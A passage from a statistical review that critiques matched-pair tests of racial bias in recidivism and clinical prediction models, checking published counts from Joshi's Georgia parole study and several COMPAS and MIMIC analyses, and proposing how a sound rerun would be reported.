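Joshi matched 14,801 Black people to a pool of 10,949 white people, so some white people had to be matched more than once. If one of them has an unusually low predicted risk, the differences in all their pairs are likely to have the same sign. The ordinary test treats the pairs as independent. It also allows impossible labellings, in which the same person is white in one pair and Black in another.

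Suppose 1,000 discordant pairs split 550 to 450. For independent pairs, z is 3.2 and the p-value is 0.002. But if the pairs use only 100 different neighbours, ten times each, the true chance variation is larger by a factor of:

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of pairs per neighbour and ρ is the correlation between the results of pairs that share one. With m = 10 and a correlation of just 0.1, z falls to 2.3 and the p-value rises to 0.02. If all ten pairs always lean the same way, there are really only 100 coin tosses, z is 1 and the p-value is 0.32.

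Guo and Rothenhäusler still generally recommend reusing neighbours, because it prevents the shortage of partners that leads to poor matches when one group is small. They use a regression instead of the swap test, and include each neighbour once, weighted by the number of times they were matched. Joshi's searches in both directions don't solve the problem, because they draw on the same people and so don't independently confirm each other.

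### Predictions from different models

Joshi used cross-validation to avoid testing a model on the records it was trained on. He divided the 25,750 people into 250 groups, called folds, of about 103 each, and predicted each fold with a model trained on the other 249. Two neighbours are in the same fold about 0.4% of the time, so the predictions for nearly every pair come from two different models. This adds a third term to the decomposition, the difference between the two models' predictions for the same person. Even if the models ignored race and two neighbours matched exactly on every input, their predictions could differ.

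The effect should usually be small, because any two of the models share 99.6% of their training records. Records were also assigned to folds at random, so there is no reason to expect the effect to favour one race. But because of the overlap, the 250 models are not 250 independent checks. They have all learned the same chance patterns in one dataset, and a model trained on new people might not favour the same race.

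With cross-validation, the model that predicts a person's risk is not trained on that person's outcome, but it is almost always trained on their neighbour's. Suppose a Black defendant reoffended and the white neighbour did not. In a flexible model that relies on the most similar records, the neighbour's good outcome lowers the Black defendant's predicted risk, and the Black defendant's bad outcome raises the neighbour's. The predictions move in the opposite direction to the outcomes, so the design could hide part of a real gap or even reverse it. It would be simpler to train one model on half of the people and form all the pairs in the other half. That leaves fewer pairs, but both members of a pair get their predictions from the same model, which was trained on neither of them.

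### Why every test needs an assumption

The null hypothesis behind these methods is conditional independence, which means that among people with the same covariates, race carries no information about the prediction. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that when covariates are continuous, any test of this hypothesis that is valid in every situation does no better than random guessing. If the test's false alarm rate is at most 5% whenever the hypothesis is true, its chance of detecting a real difference is also at most 5%, however large the difference or the sample.

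No two people have exactly the same value of a continuous covariate. Suppose Black defendants get risks 10 points higher than white defendants of almost the same age. A race-blind model could produce the same data if it used the exact minute of birth and the Black and white defendants happened to be born at different minutes. No sample can rule out this implausible explanation, so the analyst has to assume that race or the predictions do not change so abruptly with the covariates.

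Shah and Peters note that the theorem also covers categorical variables such as race, as long as the covariates are continuous. When a covariate has only a few values, like the class of charge, people match exactly and a valid test is possible. Kim, Neykov and colleagues show in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2022) that the difficulty of testing depends on how often people in the sample share the same covariate values. Testing can therefore be as difficult with records that have dozens of categorical entries as with continuous measurements.

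Kim and colleagues also analysed a practical option, the local permutation test, which sorts people with similar covariates into bins and shuffles the labels within each bin. The test is valid in large samples if race and the predictions change smoothly with the covariates and the bins are narrow enough. Larger samples need narrower bins, because more data make the remaining differences within a bin easier to detect. But bins that are too narrow contain too few people to reveal a real difference. They prove that these limits are close to the best possible in some cases, because the false alarm rate can approach 100% if the bins are much too wide.

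Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) extend the method to bins of just two people. The analyst forms the pairs from the covariates alone, without looking at race or the predictions, so changing the race labels would not have changed the pairs. However, many pairs contain two people of the same race and can't be used to detect racial differences. In a well-mixed population, this is true of about half the pairs if the population is half Black and half white, and of 82% if it is 10% Black.

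They prove that the false alarm rate exceeds the chosen standard by at most:

4 × Σₖ (race difference in pair k) × (prediction difference in pair k)

The race difference is the difference between the two pair members' propensity scores. The prediction difference is the total variation distance between the distributions of predictions for people with each member's covariates. With 5,000 pairs and differences of 0.001 in both, the bound is 0.02, so a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 7% of the time. With differences of 0.01, the bound is 2, which is too large to limit the false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that can be tighter for statistics that add up results over pairs, such as the matched gap.

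The bound multiplies the two differences, so it is small if either one is. For example, the predictions can vary sharply with age if the racial mix barely changes from one age to the next. This helps with a race-blind model matched on all its inputs. When two matched people get different predictions from such a model, the prediction difference is 1, so the test is trustworthy only if the propensity scores within those pairs are very close.

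### How much hidden difference would explain the result?

Propensity scores can't account for characteristics missing from the analyst's data. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed measuring how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain a result. Pimentel and Huang describe the method for medical treatments. Applied to race, it supposes that hidden characteristics can change the odds that someone with given covariates is Black by a factor of at most Γ. If a pair matches exactly on the recorded covariates, the probability that a particular member is the Black one is then at most:

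Γ / (1 + Γ)

When Γ is 1, the probability is one-half and the ordinary swap test applies. The probability can be as high as 60% when Γ is 1.5 and 67% when Γ is 2. The analyst replaces one-half with the least favourable probability that Γ allows, recalculates the p-value, and raises Γ until the result is no longer significant.

A result with a smaller p-value does not always remain significant at a larger Γ. The split of 3,710 to 3,290 has a z of 5, but it stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.08. Propensity scores of 0.52 and 0.50 within pairs would be enough to explain the split. A split of 70 to 30 among 100 discordant pairs has a z of 4, which is weaker evidence against the fair coin, yet it remains significant until Γ reaches about 1.5. A very large study can detect an imbalance so small that almost any imperfection in the matching could have caused it.

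Rosenbaum's version assumes exact matching, so Γ covers only hidden differences. In Li's version, a single value of Γ has to allow for both hidden differences and the quality of the matches. Pimentel and Huang first adjust for the estimated propensity scores, then apply Γ to whatever remains.

Γ also means something different for a model's predictions than for medical outcomes. A hidden illness can affect a patient's health without appearing in any record, but a model responds only to the inputs it receives. If a hidden difference explains the matched gap, it must work through an input that the analyst did not match on or could not see. That would count against the finding in a medical study, but in an audit the hidden input might be the proxy for race that the analyst was looking for.

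## What did the test find in recidivism forecasts built on US Justice Department data?

Joshi tested four models that forecast reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. He ran the matched-neighbour test twice on each model, starting the search once from Black people and once from white people. All eight results were statistically significant, and Joshi concluded that every model is biased against Black people. The published counts don't support that conclusion. One of the eight results favours Black people, and the people matched with each other appear to have little in common.

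### Parolees from Georgia

The data come from a forecasting contest that the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, held in 2021. According to the agency's *Putting the results into context*, they describe people who left Georgia prisons on parole between 2013 and 2015. To protect privacy, the agency removed everyone whose recorded race was neither Black nor white, including fewer than 500 Hispanic people.

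Joshi gives the size of the dataset as 250,000 records, but the tables in the same paper cover only 25,750 people, 14,801 of them Black and 10,949 white. The smaller figure is nearly right, since White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022) count 25,835 people in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*. The missing 85 probably come from rounding, because 250 equal folds of 103 people would use exactly 25,750 records.

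Reoffending here means a new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour within three years of starting parole, although Joshi sometimes describes it as a return to prison. If police arrest Black people more readily, that affects both the outcome the models forecast and the earlier arrest counts they use as inputs.

The file has 54 columns (Mohler, 2024, *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*), including age in seven bands, area of residence, the offence that led to prison, earlier arrests and convictions of several kinds, and a risk score from 1 to 10 that the parole agency assigned. Other columns record what happened on parole, such as drug tests, jobs and missed appointments. The National Institute of Justice measured these over the whole period of supervision, or up to the new arrest for people who had one. They aren't known on the day of release, so a model that uses them isn't making a forecast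 in the ordinary sense. Joshi's covariates include "drug violations", which could mean earlier arrests or failed tests on parole.

The four models were logistic regression (65.6% accurate), linear discriminant analysis (71.5%), a random forest (72.2%) and gradient boosting (73.7%). Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Predicting that everyone will reoffend would be right about 57% of the time, according to *Bias and Fairness Evaluation of Predictive Models of Recidivism* (Abraham, 2026), a high-school student's analysis of the same data.

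The figure for logistic regression looks too low. Logistic regression and discriminant analysis both classify people by a weighted sum of their records, and they usually perform about equally well. A gap of six percentage points between them suggests a problem in how the program fitted the logistic regression. Abraham got 69.4% from logistic regression. Circo and Wheeler (2022), in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, found that many different models predicted these outcomes about equally well.

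### Eight significant results, one in the other direction

Joshi paired each person with the nearest person of the other race by Mahalanobis distance, allowing the same person to be used as a match more than once, and applied the mid-p version of the McNemar test to the predictions. The largest of the eight p-values was 0.001.

The results appear as two-by-two tables of counts. The columns give the prediction for the original person, from whom the search started, and the rows give the prediction for the neighbour. A 1 means the model predicted reoffending, and a 0 means it did not. This reading can be checked against the race-flip tables in the same paper, which cover the same original people. If it is right, the column totals in the two sets of tables should match.

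The tables' counts are consistent apart from two misprints. The gradient boosting table for white originals lists 6,564 pairs in which both members were predicted to reoffend, which brings its total to 13,374 pairs, although there were only 10,949 white people. The column totals imply that the count should be 4,139. One of the random forest tables also has 6,564 in the same cell, so the number is probably a copying error. The logistic regression table for Black originals is 70 pairs short, and its count of 8,022 should be 8,092. Neither error affects the McNemar tests, because both are in cells that count pairs with matching predictions.

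Joshi published the counts in the next table but not the gaps, which are calculated from the counts. The raw gap is the difference in predicted reoffending rates between all Black people and all white people. Both gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means the model predicted reoffending more often for Black people.

| Model | Search starts from | Only Black member predicted to reoffend | Only white member predicted to reoffend | Matched gap | Raw gap |
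|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | White people | 2,403 | 2,167 | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| Logistic regression | Black people | 2,727 | 3,175 | **−3.0** | +0.9 |
| Discriminant analysis | White people | 3,005 | 2,337 | +6.1 | +4.9 |
| Discriminant analysis | Black people | 3,723 | 3,366 | +2.4 | +4.9 |
| Random forest | White people | 3,005 | 2,105 | +8.2 | +6.3 |
| Random forest | Black people | 3,654 | 3,203 | +3.0 | +6.3 |
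| Gradient boosting | White people | 2,962 | 2,357 | +5.5 | +4.7 |
| Gradient boosting | Black people | 3,726 | 3,447 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

When the search started from Black people, logistic regression predicted reoffending for the white neighbour alone in 3,175 pairs and for the Black person alone in 2,727. This highly significant difference favours Black people. Joshi nevertheless counted it as evidence of bias against them, perhaps because a two-sided p-value doesn't show the direction of a difference. Misreading the codes can't explain the disagreement, because swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 would reverse every row, and the difference for logistic regression would still be in the opposite direction from those for the other three models.

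There is another inconsistency in the raw gaps that Joshi reports in a separate test of group rates. The gaps for the last three models, 4.9, 6.4 and 4.7 points, agree closely with the table, but the gap for logistic regression is published as 2.3 points when the counts give only 0.9. A gap of 0.9 points between groups of this size has a z of about 1.6, which is not statistically significant, yet the published test statistic is 32. For discriminant analysis, the ordinary calculation gives a z of about 8, compared with a published value of 87. The last three models do predict reoffending more often for Black people, but the published statistics greatly overstate the certainty of that finding.

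In all four models, the matched gap is larger than the raw gap when the search starts from white people and smaller when it starts from Black people. This is because the neighbours, Black or white, had higher predicted rates of reoffending than their racial group as a whole. Logistic regression predicted reoffending for 72.2% of white people and 74.4% of their Black neighbours, and for 73.1% of Black people and 76.1% of their white neighbours. The apparent bias is therefore against whichever race the neighbours come from.

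White people have lower predicted risk on average, so if the matching were good, their closest Black neighbours should tend to have lower predicted risk than other Black people. In these data, those neighbours have slightly higher predicted risk.

### Neighbours who agree less often than strangers

Similar people should usually get the same prediction. We can therefore check whether the pairs contain similar people by comparing the share of pairs with matching predictions to the share we would get if we paired the original people with the same neighbours at random.

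Take discriminant analysis with the search starting from white people. The model predicted reoffending for 61.1% of the white people and 67.2% of their Black neighbours. Random pairing would produce two predictions of reoffending in 0.611 × 0.672 = 41.1% of pairs and none in 0.389 × 0.328 = 12.7% (with less rounding), for a total agreement of 53.8%. The actual agreement was 51.2%. The other tables show the same pattern, after correction of the two misprints:

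| Model | From white people: actual agreement | Expected from random pairs | From Black people: actual agreement | Expected from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.3% | 60.8% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| Discriminant analysis | 51.2% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| Random forest | 53.3% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 51.4% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

For comparison, discriminant analysis gave the same prediction 97.6% of the time when Joshi changed only the race entry in a record. Real neighbours differ in more than race, so their predictions should match less often than that, but much more often than those of people paired at random. A match rate of 51% is no sign that the matching found similar people.

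One possible cause is a poor distance measure. Stuart found that Mahalanobis matching works less well with many covariates, and the Georgia file has dozens. *Outcome Based Matching* (2017) describes how a single miscoded value in health records can inflate a covariate's variance and so reduce its influence on every match. In parole records, an entry of 900 arrests instead of 9 would do the same. Rare characteristics, by contrast, count for too much.

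Missing values also cause trouble. Abraham found that 20% of people had no drug test results and that 3,167 had no entry for gang affiliation. White and colleagues counted exactly the same number of women, so the gang entry is probably blank for every woman. If a program treats a blank as a separate category, it records sex twice, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. The same happens if a program turns the seven age bands into seven yes-or-no columns, because the last column always follows from the other six. A program that tries to invert such a matrix may stop with an error, but rounding can also let it continue with enormous, meaningless weights. The *mahalanobis_dist* function in MatchIt, a widely used matching package, avoids this by using a generalised inverse, which ignores the redundant columns.

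The published description of the distance suggests a different error. Joshi defines S in the Mahalanobis formula as the covariance matrix "between the two vectors", meaning the records of the two people under comparison. The usual choice is one matrix for the whole dataset, or the pooled matrix that MatchIt calculates from the variation within each group. A matrix calculated from only two people makes the formula useless. If d is the list of differences between them, then:

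S = ½ d dᵀ

S⁺ = 2 d dᵀ / (dᵀd)²

dᵀ S⁺ d = 2

Here S⁺ is the generalised inverse. The distance is therefore √2 for any two people who are not identical, whether they differ by one arrest or by thirty. Almost every candidate would tie for nearest neighbour, and rounding errors or the order of the file would determine the match. The program can't have taken the first person in the file each time, because all the neighbours would have had the same prediction. The wording may also be a loose description of a correct calculation.

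An indexing error could also have scrambled correct matches. For example, cross-validation often shuffles the records before dividing them into folds. If a program finds neighbours in the original order but looks up their predictions in the shuffled order, it compares each person with someone effectively random.

All these errors would reduce agreement towards the level expected from random pairs, but not obviously below it. The shortfall for discriminant analysis starting from white people is about six standard errors if the pairs are independent. A program that selected the farthest person instead of the nearest might produce such a result. But if a few people served as neighbours for thousands of others, chance could produce a larger shortfall than the standard error suggests. The eight shortfalls also aren't independent evidence, because all four models probably used the same pairs. Identifying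 the cause would require examining the program, not just the tables.

Whatever went wrong, the test in effect compared most people with a fairly arbitrary member of the other race rather than a similar one. It was therefore closer to a noisy test for statistical parity than to a test of individual fairness.

The evidence of group disparities doesn't depend on the matching. Joshi calculated that, among people who were not arrested again, the models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people, by 4.2 to 8.8 percentage points. Abraham also found higher false positive rates for Black people in all three models she tested. Her counts for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, imply rates of 38% for Black people and 30% for white people. These results don't show whether people with similar records get different predictions.

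### Why changing race has the opposite effect

Joshi also ran a race-flip test on the same four models. In two of them, the Black version of a record tended to get the more favourable prediction.

In discriminant analysis, changing white people's race entry to Black removed 265 predictions of reoffending and added none, while changing Black people's entry to white added 354 and removed none. In gradient boosting, changing white people's entry to Black removed 230 predictions and added 48, while changing Black people's entry to white added 355 and removed 84. All four results have p-values that round to zero. Changing the race entries altered more than 600 of the random forest's predictions across the two groups, but in nearly equal numbers in each direction. It altered only 69 predictions in logistic regression.

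The 69 changes add to the doubts about the logistic regression. In an ordinary logistic regression, race has a single weight, so changing the race entry moves every person's score in the same direction, as it did in discriminant analysis. But changing white people's entries to Black removed 13 predictions of reoffending and added 15. If only the race entry changed and the model had no terms combining race with other covariates, the weight on race must have been positive in some of the 250 fitted models and negative in others. The models shared nearly all their training records, so either the weight was very close to zero or the program stopped fitting before the weights had settled.

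The matched-neighbour and race-flip results can both be correct, because a race flip measures only the direct term of the matched gap and leaves out the covariate term. Here are the two terms for each model, in percentage points, ignoring any difference between the models that predicted for the two people:

| Model | From white people: direct | From white people: covariate | From Black people: direct | From Black people: covariate |
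|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −3.1 |
| Discriminant analysis | −2.4 | +8.5 | −2.4 | +4.8 |
| Random forest | +0.2 | +8.1 | +0.2 | +2.9 |
| Gradient boosting | −1.7 | +7.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |

In gradient boosting, as in discriminant analysis, the model's use of race favoured Black people, but the other differences within pairs outweighed this.

Close matching should have removed most of the covariate term. If the matches were exact on every input except race, the matched gap for discriminant analysis would equal the direct term, −2.4 points. Without matching, the covariate term is +7.3 points (the raw gap of +4.9 minus the direct term). Matching that started from Black people reduced it to +4.8, about two-thirds of its unmatched size, while matching that started from white people increased it to +8.5. The apparent bias against Black people in this model therefore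 comes entirely from differences that matching was supposed to remove, unless the model used inputs that were missing from the distance. Joshi describes a single set of covariates and mentions no such inputs.

The actual difference in arrest rates may explain why a model would give a Black person a lower risk estimate than a white person with the same record. In the contest's training data, police arrested 31.7% of Black men and 30.2% of white men within a year of release, according to White and colleagues. The figures for women were 22.2% and 19.8%. If differences in age, criminal record and other covariates imply a larger racial gap than this, a model that knows people's race can improve its predictions by lowering its risk estimates for Black people. Abraham's logistic regression also gave white people slightly higher risk estimates when the other inputs were the same.

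Joshi suggests that the race-flip results may show "reverse discrimination", but the adjustment may instead correct for differences in policing. If police arrest Black people more readily, so that a given number of past arrests reflects less serious offending, then lowering their predicted risk may bring it closer to their actual behaviour. But the outcome in these data is also an arrest, so the data can't show whether the adjustment does this.

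### How little it would take to explain the results

Even with the pairs as they stand, the p-values are much less impressive than they look. Rosenbaum's Γ measures how far hidden differences would have to tilt the odds within pairs to make a result no longer significant. For a total of n discordant pairs, of which a lean in the more common direction, Wilson gives a bound on the two-sided p-value that amounts to:

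p ≤ 2 × Pr[Binomial(n, Γ / (1 + Γ)) ≥ a]

The binomial variable is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability Γ/(1 + Γ). For discriminant analysis starting from Black people, n is 7,089 and a is 3,723. With a fair coin (Γ = 1), the p-value is below 0.0001. It rises to 0.03 at Γ = 1.05 and to 0.08 at Γ = 1.06, where the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

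The same calculation gives limits for the other tests:

| Model | Γ at which significance disappears, from white people | From Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.05 | 1.11 (favours Black people) |
| Discriminant analysis | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Random forest | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.19 | 1.03 |

A Γ of 1.03 means the member of a pair with the higher prediction has a 50.7% chance, instead of 50%, of being the Black member. Even the most robust result, with a Γ of 1.35, would no longer be significant if that chance were 57.4%.

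Sex alone could create a larger imbalance in some pairs. By White and colleagues' figures, about 61% of the men in the data and 34% of the women are Black. If all we know about a pair is that it contains a man and a woman of different races, the odds are about three to one that the man is Black. Men also tend to get higher predicted risks, averaging about 0.56 in Abraham's random forest, compared with 0.48 for women. Pairs that mismatch sex therefore tend to make the model look more biased against Black people. Joshi's tables don't show how many such pairs there were, but matches this poor could easily include enough of them, or enough mismatches in age and criminal record, to account for the smaller gaps. Reused neighbours would weaken the results further.

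### What a sound rerun would report

The data are public, so other researchers can run the test properly. The National Institute of Justice has already divided the file into training and test sets. An analyst could fit each model once on the 18,028 people in the training set and form all the pairs among the 7,807 in the test set.

The models and the distance measure should use only information available at release, which excludes drug tests, jobs and violations recorded during parole. Whether to include arrest counts and area of residence is harder to decide, because race may affect both. The parole agency's risk score is also debatable, since it is a prediction and matching on it could hide any bias it contains. A good report would show the results with and without these three.

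The analyst could match exactly on sex and age band, then use a Mahalanobis distance with the pooled covariance matrix to match on the counts of arrests and convictions. Analysing men and women separately would help. The test set contains about 4,195 Black and 2,662 white men, but only 339 Black and 611 white women. If the analyst sought a Black match for each white man and a white match for each Black woman, there would be more possible matches than people who need them in both cases, although shortages could still occur at particular ages or with particular records. The resulting gaps in predictions would describe white men and Black women respectively, so averaging them would make little sense.

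The rerun should also include the usual checks on the pairs, such as the distances within pairs, how often neighbours are reused and how many people are left unmatched. Joshi's paper lacks these checks. The number left unmatched matters here because an analyst with many covariates may have to drop people who have no close match, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes.

The rate at which predictions agree within pairs would have immediately exposed the problem in the published results. That rate needs to be compared with the rate expected from random pairing, which shows whether the matching works at all, and with the rate among equally close neighbours of the same race, which shows how much disagreement is normal at that distance.

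The results should include the full two-by-two tables, the direction of every gap, and confidence intervals that account for reused neighbours. They should cover predicted probabilities as well as yes-or-no predictions. Circo and Wheeler satisfied the contest's racial fairness rule by keeping everyone's predicted risk below the threshold, so no one could be a false positive. A McNemar test on the resulting yes-or-no predictions would find no discordant pairs, no matter how much the probabilities favoured one race.

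Each matched gap should appear beside its direct and covariate terms and the Γ at which it stops being significant. The direct term also provides a check on the program. For pairs that match exactly on every input except race, any difference between the matched gap and the effect of changing the race entry means the program has an error.

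## What have matched comparisons found in COMPAS scores, hospital care and mortgages?

Other researchers have compared matched people in data on criminal risk scores, intensive care and mortgage applications. They tested for racial gaps with regressions and t-tests, not by swapping labels within pairs as Joshi did. They also measured the gaps in different units, which makes some look larger than they are.

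Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS. ProPublica built its dataset from people who were arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 and assessed with the tool, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). ProPublica joined four sets of records by first and last name, according to the datasheet *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, so a few scores may be paired with another person's history.

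### The first matched estimates

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, devised the method behind two of the COMPAS studies. They ask what outcome each person would have had with a different race, and define two conditions:

FACE: E[Y(Black) − Y(white)] = 0, averaged over everyone

FACT: E[Y(Black) − Y(white)] = 0, averaged over Black people only

Y(Black) is the outcome a person would get if Black, and E is the average. FACE stands for "fair on average causal effect", and FACT adds "on the treated", the usual term in medical studies.

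The FACE estimate weights each person by their race's share of the whole sample, divided by its share of people with the same covariates. Suppose 40% of all defendants are Black, but 80% of those with six arrests are. A white defendant with six arrests then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a Black one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Weighting every defendant this way gives the two groups the same mix of arrest records.

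They estimate FACT by starting with people in the protected group and searching for matches. They then run a regression on the matched people and use the coefficient for race as the estimate. If the outcome is a number, such as a salary, the coefficient is in the same units. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is a difference in log-odds, which converts to an odds ratio.

In Khademi and colleagues' own test on police stops in New York, Black Hispanic men had an estimated 1.31 times white men's odds of arrest after weighting, a statistically significant difference. Four kinds of matching gave odds ratios from 1.05 to 1.38, none of them significant. Khademi and colleagues treat this as a disagreement between the two conditions, but the matched estimates were too imprecise to contradict the weighted one. They also tried exact matching on 73 covariates, but it found no matches.

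In *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, Khademi and Honavar applied FACT to COMPAS predictions of violent reoffending for 3,373 defendants. They matched 1,893 Black defendants in four ways. The last, full matching, sorts people into small groups that each contain at least one Black and one white defendant. The published coefficients, from 0.251 to 0.734, convert to these odds ratios:

| Matching method | White defendants used | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
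|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest propensity score | 780 | 2.08 | 1.26 to 3.45 | 0.004 |
| Nearest propensity score, with caliper | 910 | 1.29 | 0.83 to 1.99 | 0.257 |
| Mahalanobis distance within caliper | 852 | 1.39 | 0.79 to 2.47 | 0.253 |
| Full matching | 1,447 | 1.87 | 1.21 to 2.89 | 0.005 |

All four estimates show Black defendants at a disadvantage, but only two are statistically significant. Every method kept all 1,893 Black defendants, and the calipers brought in more white defendants than plain nearest-neighbour matching did. Both facts count against Khademi and Honavar's suggestion that the caliper discarded people who mattered to the result. The intervals overlap so much that the four results may differ only by chance.

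ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives a similar figure from regression rather than matching. Black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher violence score than white defendants with the same prior crimes, later offending, age and gender.

Khademi and Honavar's claim that their results withstand large hidden differences is much less convincing. They report that the four estimates are robust up to a Γ of 9, 7.5, 8 and 5.5, in the order of the table. But two of the four were not significant even at a Γ of 1, so they cannot remain significant at higher values. The figure for full matching is also hard to believe. For a McNemar test to remain significant at a Γ of 5.5, the Black member must have the high-risk prediction in more than 85% of discordant pairs. An odds ratio of 1.87 implies about 65%, and a result of that size would lose its significance before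 Γ reached 1.87.

### A gap of 12% or a sixth of a point?

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) used the same methods on 60,789 rows of COMPAS data, comparing Black people with everyone else. Matching gave estimates of 0.159 with the nearest propensity score, 0.124 with a caliper and 0.176 with the Mahalanobis distance within a caliper. Weighting gave 0.190. A causal forest, which compares people within many small groups that an algorithm chooses, gave 0.124. All the reported p-values for the matched and weighted estimates are below 0.001.

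They interpret these numbers as risk scores 12% to 19% higher for Black people than for similar people of other races. The standard errors suggest a different reading. For a comparison of two groups, the standard error is roughly:

SE ≈ σ / √[n × p × (1 − p)] = σ / 122.5

Here n is the 60,789 rows, p is the 44.5% of rows for Black people, and σ is the spread of outcomes that the covariates leave unexplained. COMPAS scores have a standard deviation of 2.62, which gives a standard error of about 0.021, or less if the covariates explain part of the variation. The published standard errors are 0.015 to 0.017. For a yes-or-no rating, σ could be at most 0.5, so the standard error would be at most about 0.004.

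The estimates are most likely in points on the ten-point scale, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the models as logistic regressions, which would make the estimates log-odds. A log-odds estimate from this many rows should have a standard error of at least 0.016, slightly more than the 0.0148 they report for weighting, and a causal forest doesn't produce log-odds.

A gap of 0.159 points is equivalent to about one Black person in six scoring one point higher than their match and the rest scoring the same. It is 4.4% of the average score of 3.58. Across all the methods, the gap ranges from 3.5% to 5.3% of the average, less than a third of the published percentages. Married people score about 0.32 points lower than similar unmarried people under the same methods, which is twice the gap for race.

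Cofone and Khern-am-nuai calculate that Black people in these data were about twice as likely as others to get a high-risk rating. Matching removed most of that disparity, possibly because of the choice of covariates.

### What the COMPAS matches left out and put in

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but none of the covariates they list covers earlier arrests, convictions or the current charge. They list sex, year of birth, language, marital status, legal status, custody status, the agency, the year and type of assessment, the risk scale and the recommended supervision level. A 30-year-old on probation for a first offence could therefore be matched with a 30-year-old on probation after ten offences. If Black people in the data have longer criminal records, some of the gap may come from that difference.

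The supervision level, a recommendation from 1 to 4 for how closely to supervise someone, probably has the opposite effect. Northpointe has advised higher levels of supervision for high-risk offenders. If the level follows from the score, matching on it hides bias in the score.

Suppose COMPAS adds two points to every Black person's score, and scores of 1 to 4 lead to level 1 and scores of 5 to 7 to level 2. A Black person whose record alone merits a 4 gets a 6 and is at level 2. The matched white person must also be at level 2, so they scored between 5 and 7 and probably have a worse record. The two scores will be close, even though COMPAS added two points to one of them.

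These two problems could bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the published results don't show which bias is larger. A rerun should add prior arrests and drop the supervision level.

Most people also seem to appear in the data three times. COMPAS gives separate scores for the risks of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court, and each scale accounts for a third of the rows, which implies about 20,000 assessments. *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination* lists 60,843 entries in ProPublica's file, so that file probably already had a separate row for each score.

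Treating three rows about one person as three people makes the results look too certain. In the worst case, where the three scores carry no more information than one, the true standard errors are √3 (about 1.7) times as large. The smallest matched t-value would then fall from 7.1 to 4.1, which is still highly significant, so repeated rows don't explain the gap. Reused neighbours would weaken the evidence further.

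Having three scores per person also means that one person's violence score may be matched with another's score for failing to appear. This can happen because everyone has all three scores, so the type of scale is unrelated to race and does not affect the propensity score. These mismatches should add noise without favouring either race.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression to reproduce the high or low COMPAS ratings. It reproduced the rating correctly for 81% of Black people and 90% of others. A permutation test with 10,000 rearrangements showed that this difference in accuracy was larger than chance would explain, but the test did not involve matched pairs.

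Their headline finding, that AI models amplify bias, is based on group rates, so it doesn't come from matching either. The logistic regression rated Black people as high risk at 2.66 times the rate for others, compared with 2.07 times in the original COMPAS ratings.

### Why did matching widen the gap?

Wang and colleagues trained their own random forests, so their results describe those models and not the COMPAS scores or the decisions of doctors. One model predicted rearrest for 5,153 Black and 3,579 white people in the COMPAS data. The other predicted whether sepsis patients in MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records, would get no ventilation, supplemental oxygen or invasive ventilation. After dropping the German credit and US income data for lack of overlap, they applied CFair, their two-stage matching procedure, to these two datasets:

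| Average difference in prediction | Everyone | Matched people | Unmatched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 0.275 | 0.442 | 0.218 |
| Ventilation (MIMIC) | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.048 |

Paired t-tests gave p-values below 0.001 for both matched gaps. A paired t-test compares the average difference within pairs with its standard error. With many independent pairs, it gives nearly the same result as swapping labels.

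Wang and colleagues don't state the number of pairs, but their accuracy figures give a rough idea. A model's accuracy for a whole group is a weighted average of its accuracy for the matched and unmatched members, so:

matched share = (accuracy for all − accuracy for unmatched) / (accuracy for matched − accuracy for unmatched)

For Black people in the COMPAS data, this is (0.629 − 0.624) / (0.670 − 0.624), or 11%, which is about 560 people. The same calculation gives about 510 white people. In the hospital data, it gives about 290 Black and 210 white patients, though rounding makes the figure for white patients very uncertain. The COMPAS data therefore probably had around 500 pairs, and the hospital data between 200 and 300.

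A matched gap can legitimately be larger than the raw gap if the model is more biased among the people who have matches. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation and show how it can happen with an artificial example. In it, a model gave similar people similar predictions but produced a gap of 0.445 between the groups as a whole. Raising the decision threshold for the smaller group from 0.5 to 0.85 cut that gap to 0.065. But the model then turned down nearly all the members of that group who had matches and would otherwise have got a favourable decision, and the matched gap rose from 0.038 to 0.708. This is a good reason to check matched people whenever someone adjusts a model to equalise group rates.

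It doesn't explain the COMPAS result, because the published error rates contradict the published gap. Among matched Black people, the model predicted rearrest for 26.6% of those whom police did rearrest and 19.7% of the others. Its overall accuracy of 67.0% implies that police rearrested about a quarter of them. The model therefore predicted rearrest for about 0.25 × 26.6% + 0.75 × 19.7%, or 21%. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

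| Predicted to be rearrested | Black people | White people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44% | 27% | 17 points |
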